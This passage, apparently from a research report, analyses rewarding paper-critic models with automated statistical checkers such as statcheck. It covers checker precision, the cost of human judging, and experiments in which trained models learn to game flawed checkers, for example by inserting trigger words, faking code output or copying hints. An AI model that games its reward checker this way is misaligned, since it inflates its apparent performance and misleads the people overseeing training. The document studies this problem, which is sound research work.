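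Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models to write code on 250 tasks under two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong programs, always the same ones. The replacement set had about 105 tests per task. After 400 steps with five runs each, the main model was only 0.20 points better with the stricter tests, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Yet the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training run was short.

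The direction of the errors may explain the difference. A wrong answer key rewards a wrong answer and withholds the reward from the right one. A weak test accepts some wrong programs, but correct programs still earn their reward. Raw flags are like weak tests, because a critic that flags a corrected p-value can still earn a reward for flagging a real error elsewhere in the paper. So the losses in Zhu and Kang's experiments probably overstate the harm from rewarding raw flags, at least where the benign flags share no feature that a critic could learn.

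Zhang's audit also shows why a second program can't replace a person. It covered all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Only 47.57% were verifiably wrong. A trainer who trusted the stricter tests would have counted the others as errors too.

### The price of 100,000 judgements

Suppose a checker produces 100,000 flags and a person needs five minutes to judge each one, half the time assumed earlier. Judging them all would take about 8,300 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work for one person.

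Five minutes per flag may be optimistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Because 908 of the criticisms had two judges each, that averages 7.3 minutes per judgement. At that rate, 100,000 flags would take about 12,100 hours. But the scientists' task was harder than checking a flag, which points to a single number. They rated each criticism for correctness and, if it passed, for significance and evidence, and most papers came with supplementary files.

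Ryu and colleagues paid doctoral students £46 for an annotation task expected to take two to three hours. At that rate, £15 to £23 an hour, 8,300 hours would cost roughly £130,000 to £190,000. Professors would cost more. One of Plesner and colleagues' training runs used about 64 hours of processor time on H100 chips, so the labels could easily cost more than the training. But the trainer pays for the labels once and can use them for every later critic.

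A trainer can also collect fewer flags and judge all of them. Zhu and Kang improved their database models by checking 600 items and correcting the 372 faulty ones. Judging 600 flags at 7.3 minutes each would take 73 hours. But Zhu and Kang compared clean and faulty versions of the same 600 items. They did not test the choice a trainer with a fixed budget has to make, between a few hundred judged flags and 100,000 raw ones.

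### How far the judges agree

Adjudication also assumes that people judge correctly. When two scientists rated the same criticism for Kim and colleagues, they agreed on whether it was correct in 85.8% of cases. But the scientists called most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.82. The scientists agreed on significance, which they rated at three levels, in only 59.9% of cases. A trainer who wants critics to find errors that matter would therefore be relying on judgments about which experts often disagree.

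People should agree more often on whether a paper corrected its p-values, because that question is more factual. Even judges who disagreed as often as Kim and colleagues' scientists would help. If two judges make independent mistakes at the same rate and disagree on 14.2% of flags, each is wrong about 7.7% of the time. In the invented example, one such judge would accept 369 of the 400 real errors and 15 of the 200 benign discrepancies, raising precision from 67% to 96%.

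A second judge for every flag, and a third where the first two disagree, would cut the error rate to about 1.7% but more than double the work, from 8,300 hours to about 17,800. The error rate would be higher if the judges tended to make the same mistakes, for example if both overlooked a correction that appears only in a supplement.

### A model as the judge

Ryu and colleagues avoided most of this expense by having GPT-5.4 judge all 23,215 review points in their dataset, which came from 989 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had written 62.4% of the points and GPT-5.2 the rest. GPT-5.4 scored each point on soundness, connection to a main claim and severity, and a point counted as high-quality if it scored well enough on all three.

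To test these labels, three doctoral students rated 226 of the points, about 1% of the dataset, from seven papers. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of students and between the students and the model.

| | Human–human | Human–model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| Connection to a main claim | 0.606 | 0.611 |
| Severity | 0.557 | 0.563 |
| High-quality or not | 0.597 | 0.624 |

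GPT-5.4 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was not close in either case. If two judges each accepted 27% of points, the share GPT-5.4 accepted in the whole dataset, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.6, they would disagree on about 16% of points. Each would reject about three in ten of the points the other accepted. GPT-5.4's correlation with the students was slightly higher than their correlation with each other (0.624 against 0.597), but this doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. The difference rests on seven papers, and a more consistent judge can correlate better with everyone else while having a bias of its own.

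GPT-5.4 may favour the reasoning of a closely related model. It labelled about 58% of the human-written points as not sound, compared with about 23% of GPT-5.2's. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found hardly any such gap between people and AI. They judged 92% of the points by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, 79% of those by the worst, and 82 to 86% of those by three AI reviewers. This contrast could also arise because the papers and scales differ, or because ICLR reviews are worse.

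Ryu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-5.4's soundness judgements and used it in place of GPT-5.4 while training PaperCritic. Another model judged substance and matched PaperCritic's points with high-quality points from the dataset. The reward was the F1 score calculated from the resulting precision and recall. The small model's soundness scores had a correlation of only 0.407 with GPT-5.4's, yet PaperCritic's F1 score rose to 45.1, from 11.2 before training. When the researchers used the same small model without the imitation training, its soundness scores were unrelated to GPT-5.4's, and PaperCritic's precision was 20.4%, compared with 47.4% with the trained judge. PaperCritic therefore learned substantially from a mediocre judge but not from a useless one, although each result comes from a single run.

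People usually guard against one judge's mistakes by asking several judges, but this works less well when the judges are models. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper coincided in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes a similar "hivemind effect" in AI-written reviews for ICLR 2026.

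Kim and colleagues also identified the weaknesses behind most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms. The models had a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, lost track of content across long papers and supplements, and treated minor issues as serious. All three weaknesses would matter in judging flags. For example, a model might fail to account for a field's routine practice of printing corrected p-values, or miss a note in a supplement that the p-values are corrected. The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Newer versions of all three now exist and may do better.

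A model that judged flags before training began would have one advantage over PaperCritic's reward models, because it would see only the papers and the flags, and the critic could not learn to sway it with wording. But any regular mistake in its verdicts would affect the rewards on every training pass. If it always missed corrections described in a supplement, flags on the corrected p-values would keep earning rewards, just as they did when raw flags were rewarded. The trainer would find out only if a person read some of the papers.

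## How often real checkers of papers are wrong

The 67% precision in the invented example was an assumption. People have checked the flags of a few real checkers against the papers, and statcheck is the most disputed case. It marked 9.7% of the 258,105 results in Nuijten and colleagues' collection as inconsistent, including 1.4% as grossly inconsistent. That is about 25,000 flags in 8,273 papers. If 60% of statcheck's flags are right, as one comparison with hand-checked papers suggests, about 10,000 of these are wrong.

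### Statcheck against 48 hand-checked papers

That comparison comes from *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2017). Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar had earlier gone through 49 papers from two psychology journals by hand, copying out the t, F and chi-square tests presented as significant and checking their p-values. One paper has since been retracted for misconduct. The other 48 yielded 1,120 results. Statcheck detected 685 of these (61%), and Nuijten and colleagues compared the automated and manual checks of each one.

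They reported a true positive rate of 85.3 to 100% and an overall accuracy of 96.2 to 99.9%. Specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, was 96.0 to 100%. The ranges are wide partly because statcheck has an optional search for phrases such as "one-tailed", which leads it to accept some mismatches. The researchers also counted errors under two rules, and the stricter one reclassified as errors 18 results that the hand coding had accepted. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis (Pleunes, 2025), reprints the counts needed to calculate the precision of the flags.

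| What counts as an error | One-tailed search | Real errors flagged | Sound results flagged | Real errors missed | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the hand coding | off | 34 | 26 | 0 | 96.2% | 57% |
| Errors in the hand coding | on | 29 | 19 | 5 | 96.5% | 60% |
| Stricter rule | off | 52 | 8 | 0 | 98.8% | 87% |
| Stricter rule | on | 47 | 1 | 5 | 99.1% | 98% |
| Gross inconsistencies only | off | 8 | 6 | 0 | 99.1% | 57% |
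| Gross inconsistencies only | on | 7 | 0 | 1 | 99.9% | 100% |

The validity study originally printed a 5 instead of a 1 in the fourth row of this table. Pleunes found the error by recalculating the study's percentages, and the developers corrected it.

### How 96% accuracy goes with 57% precision

34 of the 685 results were wrong according to the hand coding, a base rate of 5.0%, the same as in the invented example. A program that flagged nothing would therefore have been 95.0% accurate. Statcheck's accuracy was barely higher, at 96.2%, although it caught every error in that setting. For gross inconsistencies, of which there were only eight, a program that flagged nothing would have been 98.8% accurate, compared with 99.1% for statcheck.

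Statcheck's two error rates are good. With the one-tailed search off, its J is 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the invented checker. But there were 19 sound results for every wrong one, so a false positive rate of 4% produced 26 benign flags alongside the 34 real ones. With the search on, the true positive rate was 85.3% and the false positive rate was 2.9%. At those rates, precision would be 76% in a literature where 10% of results are wrong and 23% in one where 1% are.

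The 60% is also imprecise. Even if the 48 flags were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 46 to 73%. They aren't, because an author who corrects one p-value usually corrects the others in the same paper. Eleven of the 19 benign flags came from a single type of correction, which apparently only two papers in the sample used.

### Whether a corrected p-value is an error

The Huynh-Feldt correction applies when the same people take part in several conditions. The usual F test then assumes that the differences between two conditions have the same variance for every pair of conditions (sphericity). When the data violate this assumption, the p-value tends to be too small. The correction multiplies the degrees of freedom by a factor ε between 0 and 1, which raises the p-value. The Greenhouse-Geisser correction does the same with a different estimate of ε.

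Many authors print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom. For example, a paper by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt and two colleagues reports F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053. Statcheck recalculates the p-value as .038 from the printed 3 and 21, and because .038 is below .05, it reports a gross inconsistency. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2017) defends reporting the original degrees of freedom. He argues that fractional degrees of freedom confuse readers and that the original ones show which hypothesis the authors tested. In his view, the paper only has to state that it applied the correction.

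Statcheck's developers regard the same string as inconsistent because the p-value does not follow from the numbers beside it. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) recommend in *statcheck* that authors print the fully corrected result, including the degrees of freedom. For a Bonferroni correction, they advise dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests instead of multiplying the p-value.

Both sides agree on what statcheck does with such a result, so their dispute is partly about what counts as an error. The validity study's stricter rule follows the developers' definition and counts the eleven Huynh-Feldt results as errors, along with seven results printed as "p = .000", which is impossible because a p-value is never exactly zero. Counting these 18 flags as errors raises precision from 60% to 98%. A trainer could instead count "p = .000" as an error but not a disclosed correction, which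 would make 36 of the 48 flags real, or 75%.

A research critic's wording matters here too. "This p-value does not match the printed degrees of freedom" is true of Schmidt's paper, but "this result is actually significant" is false. Both statements would get the same reward if it depended only on whether the result appears in a list of flags.

For the gross inconsistencies in the last two rows of the table, the hand-coded set included only results that the papers presented as significant. It could not have included Schmidt's p = .053 or any other result that a correction had pushed above .05. A correction can produce a gross flag in exactly those cases, so the 100% precision in the last row doesn't cover them.

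### How many flags come from corrections

In 2015 Nuijten and colleagues considered corrections too rare to matter, after finding "Bonferroni" in 0.3% of their 30,717 papers and "Huynh-Feldt" in 0.03%. Schmidt searched about 800 papers in his own collection, which is not a random sample, and found the terms in 7.6% and 0.8%. He also doubted their figures because two of the 49 hand-checked papers used a Huynh-Feldt correction. If the true rate were 0.03%, the chance of finding two or more would be about one in 10,000.

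In the validity study, the researchers acknowledged that corrections were more common than first estimated, then tested whether corrections explain the high number of flags. In papers that used one of five corrections, statcheck read 5,606 results and flagged 798. The researchers associated 97 of those flags, or 12.2%, with a correction. The share was 33.3% for Greenhouse-Geisser, 19.2% for Huynh-Feldt, 9.2% for Bonferroni, and zero for Tukey and Scheffé, two procedures for comparing several groups.

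This supports the developers' claim that corrections are not the main cause of statcheck's flags. These numbers alone don't establish Pleunes's further conclusion that most of the flags are real errors, because the other 701 include benign ones with different causes.

The direction of the mismatch gives another rough limit on how many flags corrections can explain. Corrections of these kinds make a p-value larger, so they can't explain a printed p-value that is too small. Schmidt cites Daniël Lakens's reanalysis of the 2015 data, in which about a third of the flagged p-values were larger than the ones statcheck recalculated. If that is right, corrections account for at most about a third of the 25,000 flags. In Schmidt's own paper, the printed p-value was below the recalculated one in all four real errors and above it in all 14 benign flags, a pattern a critic could learn.

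### Results that statcheck misses or misreads

Schmidt's main objection to the validity study is that its published true positive rate leaves out the 435 results that statcheck never read. He assumed in effect that these contain errors about as often as the others, which adds about 22 missed errors to the five in the table. On that assumption, statcheck catches 29 of about 56 errors, a true positive rate of 0.52. The correlation between a flag and a real error (phi) is then 0.54, on a scale where 0 is a useless checker and 1 is a perfect one.

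Some of the unread results could not have been read by anyone, because the paper gives no p-value to check. Pleunes went through most of the hand-coded list again and found 45 such entries. Removing them raises Schmidt's estimate only from 0.52 to about 0.54.

Schmidt's recount leaves precision at 60%, since statcheck can't flag a result it doesn't read. But J falls from 0.82 to 0.50, which means a critic would earn nothing for nearly half of the real errors it could report. When Nuijten and colleagues compared an earlier version of statcheck with the same hand-checked papers, most of the results it missed were in a table or had an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value.

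Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that a small difference in punctuation can also make statcheck miss a result. He ran the program on 187 invented strings, and it missed results with a semicolon instead of a comma before the p-value, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or an effect size in the middle. He expects the share of missed results to grow because many journals now ask for effect sizes.

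Böschen also found false readings. When he put each letter of the alphabet, in upper and lower case, in front of "(12)=.3, p<.05", statcheck misread 43 of the 52 strings as chi-square tests. It made the same mistake with R², a common measure of how well a model fits. Such a misreading produces a meaningless p-value and usually a flag. Because Böschen invented the strings, the experiment doesn't measure how often these errors occur in papers. He discloses that he developed a rival extraction tool.

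He reports that the 2023 update of statcheck fixed none of the bugs he had described two years earlier. In August 2026 the program's website (Nuijten and Epskamp, 2024, *statcheck on the web*) still referred readers to the 2017 validity study for evidence of accuracy.

### Benign flags and what the paper reveals about them

A judge, or a critic, can recognise a benign flag only if the explanation is somewhere in the material it reads.

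| Cause of the flag | Where the explanation is |
|---|---|
| P-value multiplied by the number of tests | In the methods section or a note, if the author names the correction |
| Huynh-Feldt or Greenhouse-Geisser correction | In the same places, but recomputing the p-value also requires ε |
| One-tailed test | Anywhere in the paper, or nowhere if the author didn't mention it |
| One-tailed test with an effect in the unexpected direction | In the stated hypothesis and the sign of the effect |
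| "p = .000", copied from software that rounds | In the flagged string itself |
| Faulty text extraction | On the original page, but often not in the converted text |

One-tailed tests are difficult for statcheck because it searches papers for words such as "directional", and a word used about one test can excuse a mismatch in another. The program missed five real errors in the 48 papers this way. With the search off, it wrongly flagged eight one-tailed tests. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, describes a case the search doesn't solve. If a researcher predicts a decrease and finds an increase, the correct one-tailed p-value is one minus half the two-tailed value, but statcheck flags it as an error.

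Rounding causes few benign flags, because statcheck allows for it. Only one of the 19 was a rounding problem, and it came from a bug in the one-tailed search. Rounding can also be a real error. Lakens found papers that had rounded a p-value such as .059 down to .05, which makes a nonsignificant result look significant.

Some errors arise when a paper is converted to plain text, before any statistics are checked. Publishers sometimes insert symbols such as "=" or "<" as images, which the conversion drops or replaces with something else. Böschen gives the example of an equals sign that becomes the digit 5. In Schmidt's paper, a chi-square value lost its Greek letter, so the report on it listed a test named "2". A critic needs to see the original page, not just the converted text, to discover such a mistake. Nuijten and Polanin recommend using web versions of papers instead of PDF files because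 of these conversion errors.

Even a confirmed mismatch may not show which number is wrong. According to the manual, statcheck treats the p-value as the wrong one, but the typing error may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom. Of the five real errors in two of Schmidt's papers, only two were in the p-value. A critic that correctly flags a mismatch could therefore still be wrong to tell the author to change the p-value.

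### Fifty thousand papers on PubPeer

Raw flags had a large public trial in 2016. Starting in late August, Chris Hartgerink, a co-author of the prevalence study, used statcheck to scan about 50,000 psychology papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Nobody read the papers first. Each report ended with a warning that its results were not definitive and needed manual inspection.

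Schmidt inspected statcheck's reports on two of his own papers. In the first, statcheck had read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which 4 were real errors. In the second, it had read 51 of 82 and flagged 17, of which 1 was a real error. Across both papers, 5 of 35 flags were real errors, a precision of 14%. This result can't be taken as typical, because Schmidt wrote about these papers after the reports annoyed him, and his field relies on repeated measurements and therefore on the correction that statcheck handles worst. But it shows that precision in one line of research can be far below a general figure of 60%.

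The benign flags also caused a social problem, because PubPeer was known for exposing forged data and authors couldn't tell whether a flag was a reminder to proofread or an accusation. In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the executive board of the German Psychological Society asked that authors be able to check and comment on a report before it was published, and that false positives be removed from the site immediately. The board also wanted no one to use statcheck in articles or public posts until it was known how many false positives and false negatives it produced.

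The developers answered five days later in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016). They described the posting as Hartgerink's independent project and pointed out that any author could reply on the site. They had earlier written privately to authors about errors, but no documented correction had followed. On accuracy, they cited the comparison in the prevalence study and the limitations they had published with it. They added that no diagnostic tool is completely accurate and that this is no reason to leave errors uncorrected.

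Detailed error rates for statcheck first appeared in the validity study. In May 2017 Schmidt wrote that statcheck's comments on PubPeer, including the demonstrably wrong ones, were still uncorrected. The only review had come from authors who objected and from an anonymous volunteer who corrected statcheck's calculations in many threads. If a trainer rewards raw flags, no author sees them, so nobody has a reason to object.

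### GRIM and the choice of means to test

The GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016, needs even more context than statcheck, because the possible means depend on the number of questions as well as the number of people. If N people each answer L questions in whole numbers, the possible means of all their answers are 1/(N × L) apart. The earlier mean of 3.45 is impossible for 25 people answering one question. If they answered four questions and the paper reports the mean of all the answers, the possible means are only 0.01 apart, so any mean with two decimals is possible. The test is useless for means with two decimals once N × L reaches 100.

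Brown and Heathers made this mistake themselves. They asked authors for data to follow up on inconsistent means, and in one case the data showed that the original article was right. The article had correctly described the measure as an average of several items, but Brown and Heathers overlooked this, even though they knew the GRIM test better than anyone. The test's precision depends heavily on this kind of judgement, because a person has to decide which means qualify before doing any arithmetic.

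Pleunes tried to automate that judgement with a language model, which had to find each mean, its sample size and the type of data behind it, often paragraphs apart. The script had a low true positive rate, partly because the model often failed to determine whether the test applied to a mean. A trainer who wants many GRIM flags would therefore first need a better way to select the means.

### Checkers that use language models

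Pleunes had more success with a new version of statcheck. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts the test results and any mention of a one-tailed test or of ε, and ordinary code then recalculates the p-values. Running the extraction three times cost about two cents per paper. In 40 of the hand-checked papers, the script and the hand coding shared 805 results. The script flagged 64 of these, and 53 were real errors according to the hand coding, a precision of 83%. Seven of the eleven benign flags were for results reported as "p = .000". In three others, the model had misread the sign before a p-value, and in the last it had mistaken a one-tailed test for a two-tailed one.

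The improvement over statcheck's 57 to 60% is promising, but the two figures come from different sets of results. Pleunes left out eight papers with results in tables, and the rest contained few corrected p-values. The script doesn't handle Bonferroni corrections.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 for a much wider task, finding objective mistakes of any kind in AI papers, such as invalid steps in a proof, wrong calculations, or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass by GPT-5 removes likely false alarms. A trainer could reward this checker's flags in the same way as those of a mechanical check, although it is not a fixed program. It costs less than 50 cents per paper. In 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal, it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

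To measure precision, the researchers randomly sampled 60 papers in which the checker had found at least one potentially substantive mistake, and divided the papers among themselves. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags, or 83.2%. Kim and colleagues' scientists judged a similar share of AI reviewers' criticisms correct. The sample excluded papers with only minor flags, so the result may not apply to them. The researchers were also evaluating their own tool and could see its argument for each flag.

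Most of the confirmed mistakes were small. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 substantive, so about 27% of all flags were both correct and potentially important. The checker itself labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed with 62 of those labels.

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's true positive rate by planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. Its false positive rate can't be calculated, because nobody can count all the correct statements in a paper that a language model might have challenged, whereas Statcheck examines a countable set of test results. J is therefore undefined for language-model checkers, and the trainer has only precision and the share of planted errors found.

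Its benign flags have different causes from statcheck's. In one paper, text recognition had dropped a square root, so the checker flagged a formula that was correct on the page. Another paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker flagged the definition as wrong, probably because Z usually stands for something else. The researchers found the text-recognition mistakes fairly easy to spot, because each flag comes with an explanation. Statcheck gives only the recalculated p-value, so the person judging its flags has to search the paper for the reason.

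## Whether a critic learns the checker's mistakes

A person who judges a statcheck flag has to find the reason for the mismatch, but a critic in training can learn to use any sign that a result will earn a reward, without knowing the reason. Benign discrepancies often come with such signs, for example the word "Bonferroni" in the methods section, a p-value exactly three times the recalculated one, or "p = .000". Because statcheck is deterministic, it flags the same results every time the critic sees the paper.

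Advocates of raw flags expect the checker's mistakes to average out, so that real errors earn more reward and the critic gradually shifts towards reporting them. Advocates of full adjudication expect the critic to learn which results the checker reliably gets wrong and to report them increasingly often. Experiments support both expectations, but for different kinds of mistake.

### A false positive rate that moves during training

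*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic checker errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it depends on anything else in the question or the response, such as a keyword. The false positive rate stays the same throughout training when errors are random, but it can climb when they are systematic, because the model can learn to write what the checker wrongly accepts.

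In the invented example, the checker's false positive rate is 2.1% for a critic that picks results at random. If training leads the critic to draw all its wrong reports from the 150 corrected p-values, that rate rises to 100%. The checker itself is unchanged and still flags 80% of the real errors, so J on the critic's reports falls from 0.78 to −0.20.

A model can learn to exploit a systematic error only if it can find what triggers the error and produce that trigger at will. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer whose length fell within a certain range. This error was hard for the models to exploit. In most settings, the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the error only slowed training.

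### Planted errors in arithmetic

The main experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could plant errors in the checker and still know the true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. The table gives the share of single attempts at 500 further problems that were correct.

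| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
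| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, although OLMo's fell by 13.5 when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Lower error rates had small effects in other work too. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), 10% random false positives lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 46.8.

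The models learned to avoid the checker's systematic rejections. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

The systematic acceptances did far more damage. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model opened its answers with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly. Once nearly every response contains the trigger, all responses to a problem earn the same reward, and learning stops. Under the "python" rule, the model wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. For the sum above it gave −33.054, when the answer is 79.637. Qwen ended far below its untrained accuracy. Three repetitions of the main experiments and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

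### Which triggers take over

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain the trigger t

Here A* is the advantage a response would receive from a perfect checker. C is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than those without it, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers measured C for three-word phrases in the untrained model's answers. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, using a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. They describe four of these runs in detail. This report adds the product in the fourth column to their figures.

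| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

A common phrase that appears with bad answers leads to collapse; in the first run, the model repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase that appears with bad answers dies out, because correct answers without it get just as much reward and spread faster. Phrases that appear with good answers spread with them and end in a plateau.

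Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the loss follows the product of the trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and in the four runs the effect looks closer to a threshold. Between the first two rows the product only halves, yet the final reward goes from almost nothing to nearly that of clean training. The overall error rate predicts the outcome even less well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right value had a lower initial false positive rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse. The benign flags caused by corrections are also one-sided, so a critic might learn from them that p-values are usually too high, though no experiment has tested this.

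The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked only 50% of the time, while a right answer was rewarded every time, the models stopped exploiting the word.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on one step in ten, training that had plateaued was only delayed. In the "python" case, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For a critic, the nearest thing to a perfect checker is a person, so checking every second step in a single pass through the collection would require people to judge the flags in about half of the papers.

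### Leaky tests that nobody planted

In Zhang's experiment, weak code tests inflated the training reward but barely changed accuracy on held-out tasks, which suggests that a critic might not learn the checker's mistakes. The errors in those tests were already in a widely used benchmark.

Zhang looked for signs that the models had learned to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that the stricter tests would have rejected did not grow over 400 steps in any of three model families. It also did not grow in an 800-step follow-up with two of the families, though in one of them the follow-up could easily have missed a rise of four points. On the task that most persistently rewarded wrong code, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong all differed from one another, so the model had not settled on a single trick. The tests were rewarding mistakes that the models made even without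 training. When Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent weak spots, the characteristic wrong output on nine of them was at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'.

The mistakes were concentrated in tasks with leaky tests, where 45.9% of the main model's rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model were enough to predict where the mistakes would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training on leaky tests than after training on strict ones. But the effect was reversed in a second family, so it may be chance.

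One plausible reason for the contrast with "python" is that the wrong programs had nothing in common. The word "python" worked on every sum, but a program that passes three weak tests for one task is useless on the next. Benign flags include some patterns that recur across papers and some that don't. A critic learns little about the next paper from a dropped equals sign in one PDF, but a corrected p-value beside an uncorrected test statistic looks much the same in every paper that has one.

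### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey supports this division. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular inputs, which the model can't trigger, either gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm. Gupta and Joshi put Zhang's leaky tests in this last group, along with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, which lowered accuracy even though the model couldn't exploit them.

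The survey also reports collapses that didn't depend on a planted keyword. One language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened with a stock phrase, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. But in a study that planted eight biases in judges, the trained models exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

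The evidence is narrow. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from a single controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. The experiments rely heavily on Qwen models, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on one run or on one pairing of model and judge. No theory yet predicts the effect of exploitable errors under GRPO, as J does for random errors.

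It is also unclear whether larger critics would copy more or fewer of a checker's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), strong models trained on labels from weaker ones copied some of the labellers' errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. That is mildly encouraging, but the training was supervised and used no rewards, and students did worse when the errors were easy to imitate. A checker that mishandles every Huynh-Feldt correction probably makes errors that are easy to imitate.

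### A critic that chooses among fixed flags

How much of this applies to a research critic depends on what the checker reads. Suppose the trainer runs statcheck over a collection of papers once and rewards each report by looking it up in the resulting list. The critic can't create a flag, so every response to a paper without flags earns zero. This limits the undeserved reward, because the critic can report a benign flag only where one exists, whereas the arithmetic models could write "python" on any problem. Among the experiments with natural errors, Zhang's is the closest match, because the mistakes there were also tied to particular tasks.

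The critic still chooses which result to report, and the lookup doesn't distinguish real errors from benign discrepancies. Suppose two of eight responses report a real error, two report a corrected p-value, and four report unflagged results. With raw flags, the first four responses each receive an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With adjudicated flags, the two that report real errors would each receive +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training on raw flags therefore discourages the critic from reporting unflagged results but doesn't favor real errors over benign discrepancies. If a paper contains only benign flags, training reinforces only reports of those.

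A small experiment suggests that a model can learn to give wrong responses when they earn the same reward as right ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) had a language model with half a billion parameters replace digits according to rules. Their checker read only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the checker accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

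The hint is closer to a note about a Bonferroni correction than "python" is, because it is in the input and the model only has to use it. But the hint appeared in every prompt, while most papers have no such note. The fine-tuning had also already taught the model to produce accepted errors, while an untrained critic may have no habit of reporting corrected results. The starting mixture matters, as Moya and colleagues found in simulations of a much simpler learner. When 10% of the initially accepted responses were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout the recorded period. These percentages are specific to that simulation and shouldn't be read as thresholds for statcheck.

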